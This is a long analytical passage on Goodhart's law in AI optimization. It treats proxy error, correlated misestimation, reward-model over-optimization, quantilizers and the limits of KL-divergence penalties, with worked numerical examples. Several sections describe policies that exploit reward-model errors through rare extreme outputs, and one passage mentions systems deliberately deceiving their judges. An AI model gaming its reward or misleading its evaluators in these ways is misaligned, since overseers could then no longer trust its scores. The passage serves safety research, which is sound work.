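A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote that the assumptions of strict increase in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) "are doing a lot of work". These assumptions leave little room for efficiency gains. For example, someone who moves from sleeping on the floor back to a bed is better rested and gives up nothing that matters, and a negotiated settlement can leave both sides better off.

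The model allows such gains if the world starts below the cost limit, since all attributes can then rise together until it reaches the limit. After that, more of one attribute always means less of another, and cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy. The second consequence is more doubtful. An employer who cares only about output still has a reason to let staff sleep, because exhausted people produce less. Where things people value support each other in this way, a machine can pursue one without destroying the other, at least until it finds a way to separate them.

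*Constructing Goodhart* gives a reason to expect trade-offs anyway. It uses the story of a Soviet factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If the factory had started with a mould that made giant, useless nails, shrinking the mould would have improved both number and size. But the post argues that most real organizations have already made the changes that nobody objects to, so they are at or near a Pareto frontier, where any improvement in one measure worsens another. This is plausible for a well-run factory, but less so where new designs keep moving the frontier.

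In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the second theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it only says that true value would fall if the lowest levels were low enough. In Neth's example, true value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can be negative, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The machine ends at about x = 4.25, y = 0, which is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a value of 4. The theorem is too strong because its conditions exclude any measure of value that has a worst possible level, although the same failure can happen with such measures.

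Neth proposes another condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some feature omitted from the proxy start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the starting state. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, a machine that settles on the proxy's optimum then leaves the person worse off than before. Actual Balance comes close to assuming this conclusion, but it is much easier to judge whether it holds in a particular case. A university department that counts publications can ask whether it would be worse off than today if its papers had no significance, however many it published.

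### The geometry of a falling curve

True reward can also fall without competition between valued attributes. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn a policy, a rule for acting in each state. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree. The possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces.

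Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. While the policy is inside the polytope, true reward also rises if the angle between proxy and true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and this may lower true reward. True reward can fall there only if the angle between proxy and true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. The second angle shrinks as training continues, so a fall becomes more likely with more optimization.

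The same thing happens in a round region, since a disc is like a polygon with very many sides. In an example that readers of *Constructing Goodhart* worked out in the comments, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the limit is x² + y² ≤ 2. The goal's direction is 45 degrees from the proxy's. A chooser who starts at (0, 1) and increases x reaches the edge at (1, 1), where the goal has its maximum of 2. The perpendicular to the edge there is also 45 degrees from the proxy's direction. Increasing x further means sliding down the edge to (1.41, 0), where the goal is only 1.41.

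Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. True reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, and the falls were larger for proxies further from the true reward. Because the rewards were random, the figure says little about how often deployed systems behave this way. It also counts falls from the peak, so it includes runs that ended better than they began. (Given a limit on the angle, a rule for stopping early prevented every fall, but it cost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.)

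### Two falling curves with different causes

The faulty device in the previous section, which occasionally added 100 to a score, also produced a rise and fall. The device in this example instead reads a standard normal feature U without error. An option's true value equals the reading up to 3.27. Above 3.27, the options are of a different kind and their true value is 0. The table gives the average true value of the options that pass each threshold.

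| Threshold | Faulty device | Change in regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

These curves alone don't distinguish the two cases, which need different remedies. If the device is faulty, the chooser should measure the top options again with a separate device, which will expose nearly all the false scores. If the regime changes, a second measurement will only confirm the first, which was correct, so the chooser has to stop below 3.27 or find another proxy.

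The two cases also differ in how the error relates to V. The faulty device fails as often on options worth 2 as on options worth 0. Under the change in regime, only options worth 0 have errors, so the error depends on V. The error has the light tail of a normal distribution, but because of this dependence the guarantee for very light-tailed error doesn't apply, and an even lighter tail wouldn't help.

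Some authors classify cases by the curve rather than its cause. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call harmful over-optimization the "strong" Goodhart's law, a category that would fit both columns. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates their results for general-purpose AI and adds a catastrophic case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

Independent error cannot push average quality below the baseline, so a result below it is strong evidence of another cause. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example. A text generator produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The average quality of a random output is 0.74. Best-of-5 raises it to 0.84, because the highest-quality output is usually selected. Best-of-100 lowers it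 to 0.47, because the sample usually contains the rare output, which has the highest score and the lowest quality.

Real training curves are harder to interpret. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer medical questions using a grader's scores against a rubric, a list of criteria. The true score, measured on a different and harder set of questions, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. A fall from a peak is compatible with either cause. A fall below the untrained model's score would count against independent noise, if training worked like selection from the model's original answers.

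### Is the effect in the world or in the chooser's knowledge?

The extremal effect is defined in terms of the fitted region, which depends on what someone happens to have observed. This suggests that the effect is a form of ignorance. In the disc example, the average V at each score is a fixed function that rises and then falls. A chooser who knew this function would pick an option with a score near 3.65 and get what they expected. If they had measured enough options near the edge, the fitted region would include the turn and there would be no extremal effect, even though the options were the same. *Embedded Agency* similarly says that a Bayesian approach deals with the effect in principle, as long as the chooser's prior adequately reflects the possible risks.

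However, ignorance alone doesn't produce the extremal effect. If U and V are jointly normal with no boundary, a straight line fitted to a narrow range of ordinary scores is also right at every other score. Garrabrant uses this case to separate the extremal effect, which disappears, from the regressional effect, which remains. Whether extrapolation fails depends on the options and the proxy. Full knowledge doesn't remove the loss either. A chooser who knows everything about the disc but can select only by U can't expect a V above about 2.7, although options with a V of nearly 5 exist.

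Both arguments are sound, but they concern different things. The fall in average true value at high scores is a fact about the world, as is the limit it puts on what selection by the proxy can achieve. Whether a particular chooser selects beyond the point where the fall begins depends on what that chooser knows. Manheim and Garrabrant's term covers the combination, so two people can disagree about whether a given failure is extremal when the only fact they dispute is what the chooser had observed.

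The chooser's ignorance can still be harmful and hard to cure. *Embedded Agency* asks whether a chooser can use a prior to anticipate problems with proposals that a search has optimized to look good under that same prior. A strong search tends to find options that the chooser's beliefs rate too favourably, so gaps in those beliefs matter more than they would for an option picked at random.

A chooser who can observe true value directly can fill some of the gaps by checking the highest scorers instead of a random sample. In the disc example, the ten highest-scoring of 800,000 options would have an average true value of about 2.6, where the line predicts 3.2, and measuring those ten is enough to show the difference. This doesn't work when the value of an extreme option takes years to become clear, or when trying it could do lasting damage.

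## Whether independent error stays independent at the extremes

A chooser who can't observe the true value of the top scorers has to assume something about their error. The most useful assumption is that the error X is independent of the true value V, because then no amount of selection can push the average V of the chosen options below the baseline. Data from ordinary options never establish independence, and usually support only one of several weaker conditions that people easily mistake for it.

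### Four conditions that look alike

- **Uncorrelated:** X has no straight-line relation to V, so Cov(X, V) = 0.
- **Unbiased at every V:** among options with any given true value, the errors average zero. Formally, E[X | V = v] = 0 for every v.
- **Independent:** the errors have the same distribution at every true value, which covers their spread and their extremes as well as their average.
- **Independent in the fitted region:** the errors have the same distribution at every true value among options like those that someone has checked. Other options may behave differently.

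An independent error that averages zero meets all four conditions, but each of the other three can hold without independence. When independence fails, the error depends on an option's true value, or on features that also affect that value. "Correlated misestimation" is a convenient name for this, though not an established term, and it includes cases where the correlation is exactly zero.

For example, let V be standard normal and let the error be X = 0.3V − 0.1V³. V² averages 1 and V⁴ averages 3, so Cov(X, V) = 0.3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0. The proxy U = V + X has a correlation of 0.97 with V. Yet an option with V = 5 scores −6, and an option with V = −5 scores 6. No option with a positive V scores above 1.81. About one option in 80,000 scores above 2, and those options have an average V of −4.4.

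Averaging the errors at each level of V would reveal this problem, because the measure overrates some levels and underrates others. A measure can pass that check and still favour bad options.

### An unbiased error that favours bad options

Let V again be standard normal. The measure adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 to the scores of options with V between −2 and −1, about 14% of the total, and scores every other option exactly. The error is unbiased at every V and has a light tail, and the correlation between U and V is 0.80. The table compares this measure with one whose error has the same overall variance but is normal and independent of V.

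| Threshold | Share of accepted options with V between −2 and −1 | Expected V | Expected V with independent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 22% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 94% | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 99.7% | −1.3 | 3.4 |

Up to a threshold of 2, the two measures work about equally well. One option in 1,800 passes a threshold of 4, and those that pass are on average one standard deviation worse than a random pick. As the threshold rises further, expected V approaches −1, because an option with V just below −1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass than one with V near −2.

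Unbiasedness doesn't help because selection discards the underestimates. For every bad option that the measure overrates by 6, there is another that it underrates by 6, but the underrated one never gets near the threshold. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Goodhart's Curse* describes how selection generally favours options with high-variance estimates, even if each estimate is unbiased. In this example, only bad options have high-variance estimates. *Constructing Goodhart* calls it surprisingly difficult to build a model in which optimizing an almost-right proxy is worse than not optimizing at all, but confining the noise to bad options is one way to do it.

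About 136 of 1,000 sampled options would have V between −2 and −1, enough for a plot of error against true value to show the problem. Someone who computed only the correlation or the average error at each V would miss it.

The proof that independent error cannot do harm uses independence only to show that a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold. This condition can also hold without independence, for instance if a measure overrates good options more than bad ones. It fails in the example, where an option with V = −1 has a 0.6% chance of passing a threshold of 4 and an option with V = 3 has no chance. A chooser can therefore check whether a bad option could be more likely than a good one to reach a given score, without having to determine whether the error is independent.

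The same problem arises when someone trains a model on a flawed reward instead of searching among its outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* considers training that raises a reward r but pays a penalty of strength λ for departing from the original model. The best trained model multiplies the frequency of each output by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimization. The reward is r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the output's true quality and s is a spurious feature that the raters happened to reward. The frequency of outputs with quality q then changes in proportion to

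exp(αq/λ) · E[exp((1 − α)s/λ) | q].

If s is independent of quality, the second factor is the same for every q and cancels out, so training can only raise quality, but if s depends on quality, the second factor can outweigh the first.

For example, suppose half the outputs have quality 1 and s = 0, and the other half have quality 0 and s = 2 or −2 with equal odds. The spurious feature s then averages zero at both levels of quality. With α = ½, a good output gets a reward of 0.5 and a bad one gets 1 or −1. Average quality rises from 50% without training to 53% at λ = 2, then falls to 42% at λ = 0.5 and 1% at λ = 0.1.

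### A weaker assumption that fails

Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* questioned its independence assumption, and a co-author guessed that it could perhaps be relaxed to require only that V be reasonably well behaved and that the error have a light tail at every fixed value of V. A counterexample appeared in the same discussion, and Kwa and colleagues later put it in a footnote to their paper.

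In the footnote, V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The printed limit of expected V under ever harder selection is 0, but the limit is actually 1. Among options with score t and V between −1 and 1, the relative frequency of a true value v is

exp(−v²/2 − (t − v)²/8).

When t is greater than 5, the derivative of the exponent, −v + (t − v)/4, is positive for all v up to 1, so the accepted options concentrate just below V = 1. Their average V is about 0.6 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at 100. Options outside this range have no error, so they pass only if V is at least t, which is far rarer.

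The original point still holds after the correction. If every option had the same noise, expected V would grow without limit as the threshold rose, staying at about a fifth of it. Removing the noise from options outside the range makes the measure more accurate, but expected V can then never exceed 1. Participants in the discussion concluded that light-tailed independent error gives good results "for the wrong reason". A strong search finds excellent options only because the measure is as likely to overrate them as it is to overrate bad ones. Selection does no harm in the corrected example, since it still beats a random pick, but moving the noisy range down to between −2 and −1 produces the harm shown in the table above.

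Under strong optimization of an unbiased measure, the expected true value V can fall without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* poses the exercise of finding an unbiased evaluator whose optimized choice is worse than random. Its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives an example in which a coin flip decides whether an option is overestimated or underestimated by the same amount, and that amount grows quickly as options get worse. In a simple version, V is standard normal, the measure is exact for V ≥ 0, and the error for a negative V is either 2V² or −2V². Every option with V ≤ −2 and a positive error then scores at least 6. Expected V is −2.4 among options that score at least 6 and −4.2 among those that score at least 28, and it keeps falling as the threshold rises.

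According to the appendix, the method works for any distribution of V that has a finite mean and no lower limit. The appendix also includes the problem of finding an example in which the variance of the error stays below a fixed limit at every V. This is possible if each bad option has a small chance of a huge overestimate, and that chance shrinks as the overestimate grows so that the variance stays constant.

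### Dependence that ordinary data reveal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The covariance of V with the score is a + c, and the variance of the score is a + b + 2c. The average V at a given score is the score times the ratio of the two. Scores above a high threshold t bunch just above it, so

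E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With c = 0 this is the shrinkage factor times the threshold. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the factor is 0.67 at c = 0, 0.6 at c = 0.5 and 1 at c = −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance helps the goal, but their conclusion depends on the assumption that V varies more than the error does. If a = 1 and b = 4, the error varies more, and the factor is 0.2 at c = 0, 0.29 at c = 1 and zero at c = −1.

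The factor becomes negative when c is below −a. This is possible only when the error varies more than the value does (b > a), because a covariance can't be larger in size than √(ab). With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, and harder selection lowers expected V without limit. But the correlation between U and V across all options is then −0.35, so higher U tends to go with lower V even among ordinary options. A random sample of 100 options has about a 95% chance of detecting this. In a joint normal distribution, a single correlation describes the dependence at every level, so data on ordinary options can be used to predict what happens at the extremes.

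In their other case, V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the error has a power-law tail, and worse options tend to have larger errors. In the simplest version, an option with V = 1 has a 0.01% chance of an error above 10, while an option with V = 0.1 has a 41% chance. Selection then drives expected V toward its minimum of 0. At a threshold of 100, expected V is about 0.01 if the error's tail falls off as 1/x, and about 0.0001 if it falls off as 1/x². Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that expected V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what happens with independent error.

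However, the comparison holds the threshold fixed, and a fixed threshold is much stricter when large errors are rarer. A threshold of 100 admits one option in 100 under the heavier tail and one in 10,000 under the lighter one. In both versions, the average V of the accepted options is about equal to the share accepted, so a chooser who keeps the top one in a million gets an average V of about one millionth under either tail. The low V comes from how the options rank by error, and that ranking is the same in both versions. The example therefore shows that lightening the tail doesn't solve the problem when bad options have the largest errors, but not that it makes things worse for a chooser who searches a fixed number of options.

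Here too a modest sample reveals the problem, since the errors visibly shrink as V rises.

### Dependence that ordinary data cannot reveal

Suppose that V and X are independent and standard normal for almost every option, but one option in a million has U = 100 and V = −10. Such an option might be a terrible answer whose odd formatting causes a scoring program to give it a perfect mark.

A random sample of 10,000 options has a 99% chance of containing none of these bad options. A sample without them looks exactly like one drawn when the error is pure noise, so any statistical test would flag a problem at most one percentage point more often when the bad options exist than when they don't. Even across the whole population, the correlation between error and true value is only about −0.001, so measuring every option would barely help someone who looked only at that correlation.

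A large search finds what the sample missed:

| Options searched | Chance of including a false top score | Winner's expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −5.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | −10.0 |

Without the false top scores, the highest-scoring of ten million draws would have a score of about 7.5 and a true value of about half that. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million options have a false top score, a chooser would need to check about three million random options and find none that do.

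With the faulty device that occasionally added 100 to a score, the false top scorers were ordinary options with an average V of about 0. Here they have a V of −10, so a search that finds them does far worse than a random pick. A sample of 10,000 can't show which kind of rare error is present. It is equally compatible with one option in a million having U = 100 and V = 50, in which case a large search would do extremely well.

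### The case against relying on independence

The argument that a chooser can't rely on independence under strong search has three premises:

1. A check on random options supports independence only for options like those in the check.
2. A strong search picks options that such a check is unlikely to include.
3. Whatever sets these options apart from ordinary ones tends to affect both their value and the error in their scores.

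Premises 1 and 2 imply only that nobody has evidence of independence at the top. Concluding that independence probably fails there also requires premise 3.

The one-in-a-million case supports premise 1, but evidence can also come from knowing what causes the error. Someone who knows that a sensor's error comes from random electrical noise has a reason to expect independence beyond the range they tested. Few people know as much about the errors of a human judge or a trained reward model.

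Premise 2 follows from arithmetic whenever the search is much larger than the check. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave another reason to accept it. When a complex system stays close to its usual state, its many influences act almost additively, and their sum is close to normal. If someone has also worked on the measure, the remaining error is likely to be unrelated to anything they could have accounted for. Additive, independent, normal error is therefore a natural expectation near the usual state. The reader pointed out that strong optimization is interesting because it pushes the system far from that state.

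### Do features that raise the error also change the value?

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* itself gives a reason to accept premise 3. More complicated or more optimized plans probably have larger effects on the world, so their true values vary more. They are also harder to evaluate, so their errors vary more. Value and error are then dependent, because a plan with an extreme value is more likely to be complicated or heavily optimized, and so more likely to have a large error, positive or negative.

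This kind of dependence is often harmless. Suppose that at each level of complexity, value and error are independent and normal with mean zero, and that complexity scales both up in the same proportion. The shrinkage factor is then the same at every level, so expected V is linear in the score, even if complexity makes both tails heavy. If the heavy-tailed value and error were independent overall, selection could fail to raise expected V. If complexity increases the error faster than the value, expected V grows more slowly with the score, but it still can't fall below the baseline, because value and error are independent at each level and every level has the same average value.

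Selection does harm only if elaborate plans are worse on average as well as harder to judge. Suppose that 90% of plans are simple, with a standard normal V and an error with standard deviation 0.5. The other 10% are elaborate. More can go wrong with them, so their V is normal with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. Their error has standard deviation 3. The baseline, the average V of all plans, is −0.2. A threshold of 2 on the judge's score gives an expected V of 1.1, but a threshold of 5 gives −1.2, because nearly all the plans that pass it are elaborate ones that the judge badly overrated. If elaborate plans were as good on average as simple ones, expected V at a threshold of 5 would be about 0.6.

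Another reader described how the top of a ranking can differ in kind from the rest. Suppose people rate research partly by where it comes from and mark down work by an AI system, which can't change its origin. To get a high rating, its papers must make up for the penalty in other ways, so they will probably differ from other highly rated papers. Ratings could well stop tracking quality as they did before. A second reader classed this as an extremal effect, and the first replied that a high score isn't essential to it.

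Judges also share blind spots. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part common to all judges and a private part, each with variance 0.5. Averaging ten judges reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.55, but neither the average nor the median can bring it below 0.5, however many judges there are. The median of three faulty devices did nearly as well as a perfect device only because the three failed independently. If half of each device's faults come from a shared cause, the median's expected V at a threshold of 4 is only about 0.25, compared with 0.13 for a single device.

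Shared errors also give some support to premise 3. A private error may come from a judge's mood or a lapse of attention, but if ten judges make the same mistake, something about the option probably caused it. This does harm only if the features that mislead judges are more common in bad options.

The main argument for independence is that features that fool a judge need not affect a plan's value. A co-author of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* divided the features that raise a plan's rating into those that make the plan better, such as a solution to a technical safety problem, and those that don't, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone. Treating the two groups as independent is reasonable in a simple model. The co-author also expected that a feature with an extreme effect on ratings, such as a trick that gets the judge to type a huge number, would be specialized for that purpose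 and have little effect on the plan's value.

Independence between a judge's error and a plan's quality is plausible when the error comes from tone and vocabulary. It is less plausible when the plan has limited room or its producer has limited time, because persuasion then takes room or time away from substance. A system that tries to deceive its judges deliberately makes their error depend on quality, as an adversary would.

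The co-author also compared the error to a statistical residual, the part left over after making the best estimate. This comparison supports a different kind of independence. If U is the best estimate of V from the available evidence, the error is uncorrelated with U, but its covariance with V is Var(U) − Var(V), which is negative unless the estimate is perfect. The best options therefore tend to have scores that are too low. Choosing options by their scores doesn't lead to disappointment on average, because options with a score of 3 have an average true value of 3. But this holds only for the distribution of options used to fit the estimate, so it gives no protection against a search that goes beyond that distribution.

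*When is Goodhart catastrophic* mentions another possible exception. Some very good options may be easier to evaluate than ordinary ones, such as mathematical arguments written as formal proofs, which a computer can check. Easy checking of good options isn't enough, because in the harmful example above the measure scored every good option exactly and the trouble came from noise on the bad ones. Formal proofs are safer because the check also rejects invalid proofs, but the proved statement may still not be the one the chooser cared about.

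Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, and under their theorems light-tailed independent error shouldn't cause the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and value, perhaps because outputs with high error also have features that people dislike. They suggest looking for ways to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences.

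They also give two other possible explanations. A better search might find a heavy tail in the open-source models they tested, or the models used by Gao and colleagues might have had heavier-tailed errors. A light-tailed, independent error can also cause a temporary decline, as the faulty device did. The evidence therefore favours dependence but does not establish it.

Premises 1 and 2 are strong enough that nobody should rely on error staying independent at the top of a large search without knowing where the error comes from. Premise 3 is plausible for many measures, but whether the dependence does harm varies by case.

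### Is harm the plausible default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and argues that, for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, a harmful regime is "a plausible default". In this regime, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and the expected goal falls as optimization continues. According to the paper, a training objective always differs from what the developer intends, because human preferences are vague and depend on context, and because training data are finite. Whether this gap turns harmful depends mainly on whether it has a thicker tail than the goal. The paper considers a thinner tail unlikely because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. It adds that nobody can check in advance which tail is thicker, because nobody can write the goal as a formula.

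Heavy tails are weak grounds for expecting harm. Independent error can make expected V fall from a peak, which fits the paper's description of the harmful regime, but it can't push expected V below the baseline, however heavy its tail. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. The error was light-tailed in the example with noise between −2 and −1, and it was also formally light-tailed in the one-in-a-million case.

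Many small errors that are independent of one another add up to something close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, so a large number of unconstrained dimensions does not imply a thick tail.

The unconstrained dimensions are a more important source of dependence. Suppose the true value is V = p + q, and the proxy measures only p. The error is then −q, which depends on V. If p and q are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between error and value is −0.71. Selecting for p is still harmless here, because it raises p and leaves q unchanged. Leaving q out of the proxy always makes the error depend on V, but selection lowers V only if q falls by more than p rises.

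*Take Goodhart Seriously* says that optimization will sacrifice unconstrained features for tiny gains in the proxy, and cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model. That model supports the claim much better than the argument about tails does, but it depends on the disputed assumption that the things we value compete for the same resources.

The paper's point that nobody can know the regime in advance also holds for good outcomes, because a sample that can't rule out rare disasters can't rule out rare windfalls either. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't make harm likelier than benefit. To show that harm is likelier, one needs a reason why top scorers would tend to be bad, such as competition for resources or deliberate manipulation of the measure, and each reason has to be argued for the system in question.

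The paper recommends a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI, for example by stopping early to leave a safety margin. The recommendation applies even if harm isn't the default, as long as harm is possible, it would be severe or irreversible, and ordinary checks wouldn't reveal it beforehand. But according to the paper, nobody can locate the point at which optimization becomes harmful. A safety margin therefore needs a bound on the damage a given amount of search can do, and that bound must hold without assuming that the error is independent.

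## How far search can move before guarantees fail

A guarantee that holds regardless of the proxy's error must depend on how far the search moves from the reference distribution, R. Let S be the distribution of the chosen option. An option's density ratio, S divided by R, is how many times likelier selection is to produce that option than a random draw from R.

Suppose search makes each option at most k times as likely to be chosen as it would be under a random pick. The probability of a bad event is the sum of the probabilities of the options that cause it, so the event is also at most k times as likely. Likewise, if each option has a hidden loss that is never negative, the expected loss is at most k times that of a random pick. Neither bound depends on how the error relates to true value, so both hold under correlated misestimation, changes in regime and heavy tails.

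Best-of-n selection makes any option at most n times likelier than it would be in a single draw, because the winner must be among the n draws, and the chance that they include a given option is at most n times its probability. When Gao and colleagues searched 60,000 answers, they could make a terrible answer at most 60,000 times likelier. A threshold that admits a fraction q of all options makes each option that passes exactly 1/q times likelier. When a chooser takes the single highest score from an unlimited set, the increase has no finite bound.

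### Quantilizers

In a paper that MIRI announced in 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with a fixed limit of this kind, called a quantilizer. It ranks options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, so it is at most 1/q times as likely to pick any given option as the reference distribution is. Taylor contrasts this with an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely to cause a crash as the traders whose behaviour supplies the reference distribution.

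With q = 0.001, the quantilizer picks the one-in-a-million false top scorer (U = 100, V = −10) with a probability of at most 0.001, so the expected loss from it is at most 0.01. The quantilizer's expected V is about 2.4, whereas the highest-scoring of ten million options has an expected V of about −10.

*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, restates the results that make a quantilizer hard to improve on. No rule with the same cap on the ratio reaches a higher average score, because a quantilizer already puts as much probability on the top scores as the cap allows. Any rule that exceeds the cap on some option risks a larger loss, since all the hidden cost might lie on that option. The post points out that this also applies to an agent that subtracts a penalty for rare options from each score and then takes the best result. The agent still picks one fixed option, and if that option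 had a probability of one in a billion, its ratio is a billion.

*Another view of quantilizers* considers how small q should be when the chooser knows only that the proxy overestimates true value by at most c on average under the reference distribution. The selected options then have an average overestimate of at most c/q, so their expected V is at least their average score minus c/q.

Take the familiar case where V and X are independent and standard normal, but the chooser doesn't know about the independence. The average overestimate, counting underestimates as zero, is 0.4. The guaranteed V is highest, at 0.37, when the chooser keeps the top 40% of options. For the top 10% it is −1.5, although the actual expected V there is 1.2. Much of the benefit of searching harder comes from independence, so a chooser who can't assume independence can't count on that benefit. (If no value of q guarantees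 more than doing nothing would give, the agent in *Another view of quantilizers* does nothing.)

Quantilizing works less well when options can have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden costs. Suppose that one reference option in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another one in 1,000 has a hidden cost of 1,000. A random pick breaks even on average, but if the costly options have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks only those and loses 1,000. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the reference distribution gives a guarantee. The reference distribution's bad outcomes therefore have to be rare or mild, not just offset by good ones.

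The ratio also has to be measured over a whole course of action. A trading program that quantilizes each order with q = 0.5 makes any single order at most twice as likely, but over 20 independent orders it can make a particular sequence about a million times likelier (2²⁰). If each order does separate harm, the expected total harm at most doubles. If a certain pattern of orders sets off a crash, the crash can become up to about a million times likelier.

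### Why a small KL divergence guarantees less

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually keep the trained model close to the original by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(S/R) over options drawn from S. If the density ratio is at most k, the KL divergence is at most log k, so a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a KL divergence of at most about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

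The reverse doesn't hold, because an average can be small while the ratio is very large for a few options. For example, a policy that picks the false top scorer half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference distribution has a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats, less than the quantilizer's. But it is 500 times likelier than the quantilizer to pick the false top scorer, and its expected V is −5.

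Kwa and colleagues proved a result about any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean (Theorem 1). For any target average, however high, and any positive KL budget, however small, another distribution reaches the target while its KL divergence from the original stays within the budget.

The construction raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, scaling all of those scores' probabilities up evenly and all the others down slightly. Because the scores above t are all larger than t, this raises the average by at least about c. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly (c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)), where F̄(t) is the original probability of a score above t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

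For example, suppose F̄(t) = 1/t³ for scores above 1, and c = 10. The average score is 1.5 before any change and more than 16 after each change in the table.

| t | Chance of a score above t, before | After | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

By contrast, if the scores are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average, which returns to its original level as the divergence goes to zero (Theorem 2). For a standard normal quantity, a divergence of d can move the average by at most √(2d), which is 0.55 for the middle row of the table and 0.02 for the last.

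Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The model can produce any distribution of finished texts by giving each token the probability it has in that distribution, conditional on the text so far. Training could therefore produce a model that very rarely writes a text with an extremely high reward and otherwise writes as before.

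The three theorems don't assume that error and value are independent. If the proxy is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, a policy can have an enormous average score and a KL divergence near zero. By Theorem 2, its expected V then stays close to the baseline, so a high score isn't a sign of improvement. The KL limit still limits expected harm, because a light lower tail stops the average from falling far. If true value has a heavy lower tail, with rare and extremely bad outcomes, Theorem 1 applies to the losses too, and a tiny KL divergence no longer limits expected harm, though a cap on the density ratio would.

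The theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that when developers subtract a KL penalty from an unbounded reward, the reward and the divergence will probably both grow, and true value may grow with them. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They argue that once the average score is large, a model gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. A light-tailed or bounded reward prevents this, but capping rewards can create a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

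A search for exploits in an actual reward model found nothing usable. An algorithm that alters a text token by token to raise its reward reached 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary output. But the chat model had only about an e^(−1340) chance of writing that text. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so better exploits may exist.

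### Combining correlation with a stricter limit

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of S/R − 1 over options drawn from S. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of S/R instead, so χ² is much more sensitive to a few options with huge ratios. The quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a χ² of 999, and the policy that picks the false top scorer half the time has a χ² of about 250,000. In the three rows of the table above, χ² grows from 10,000 to 100,000 to 100 million while the KL divergence shrinks.

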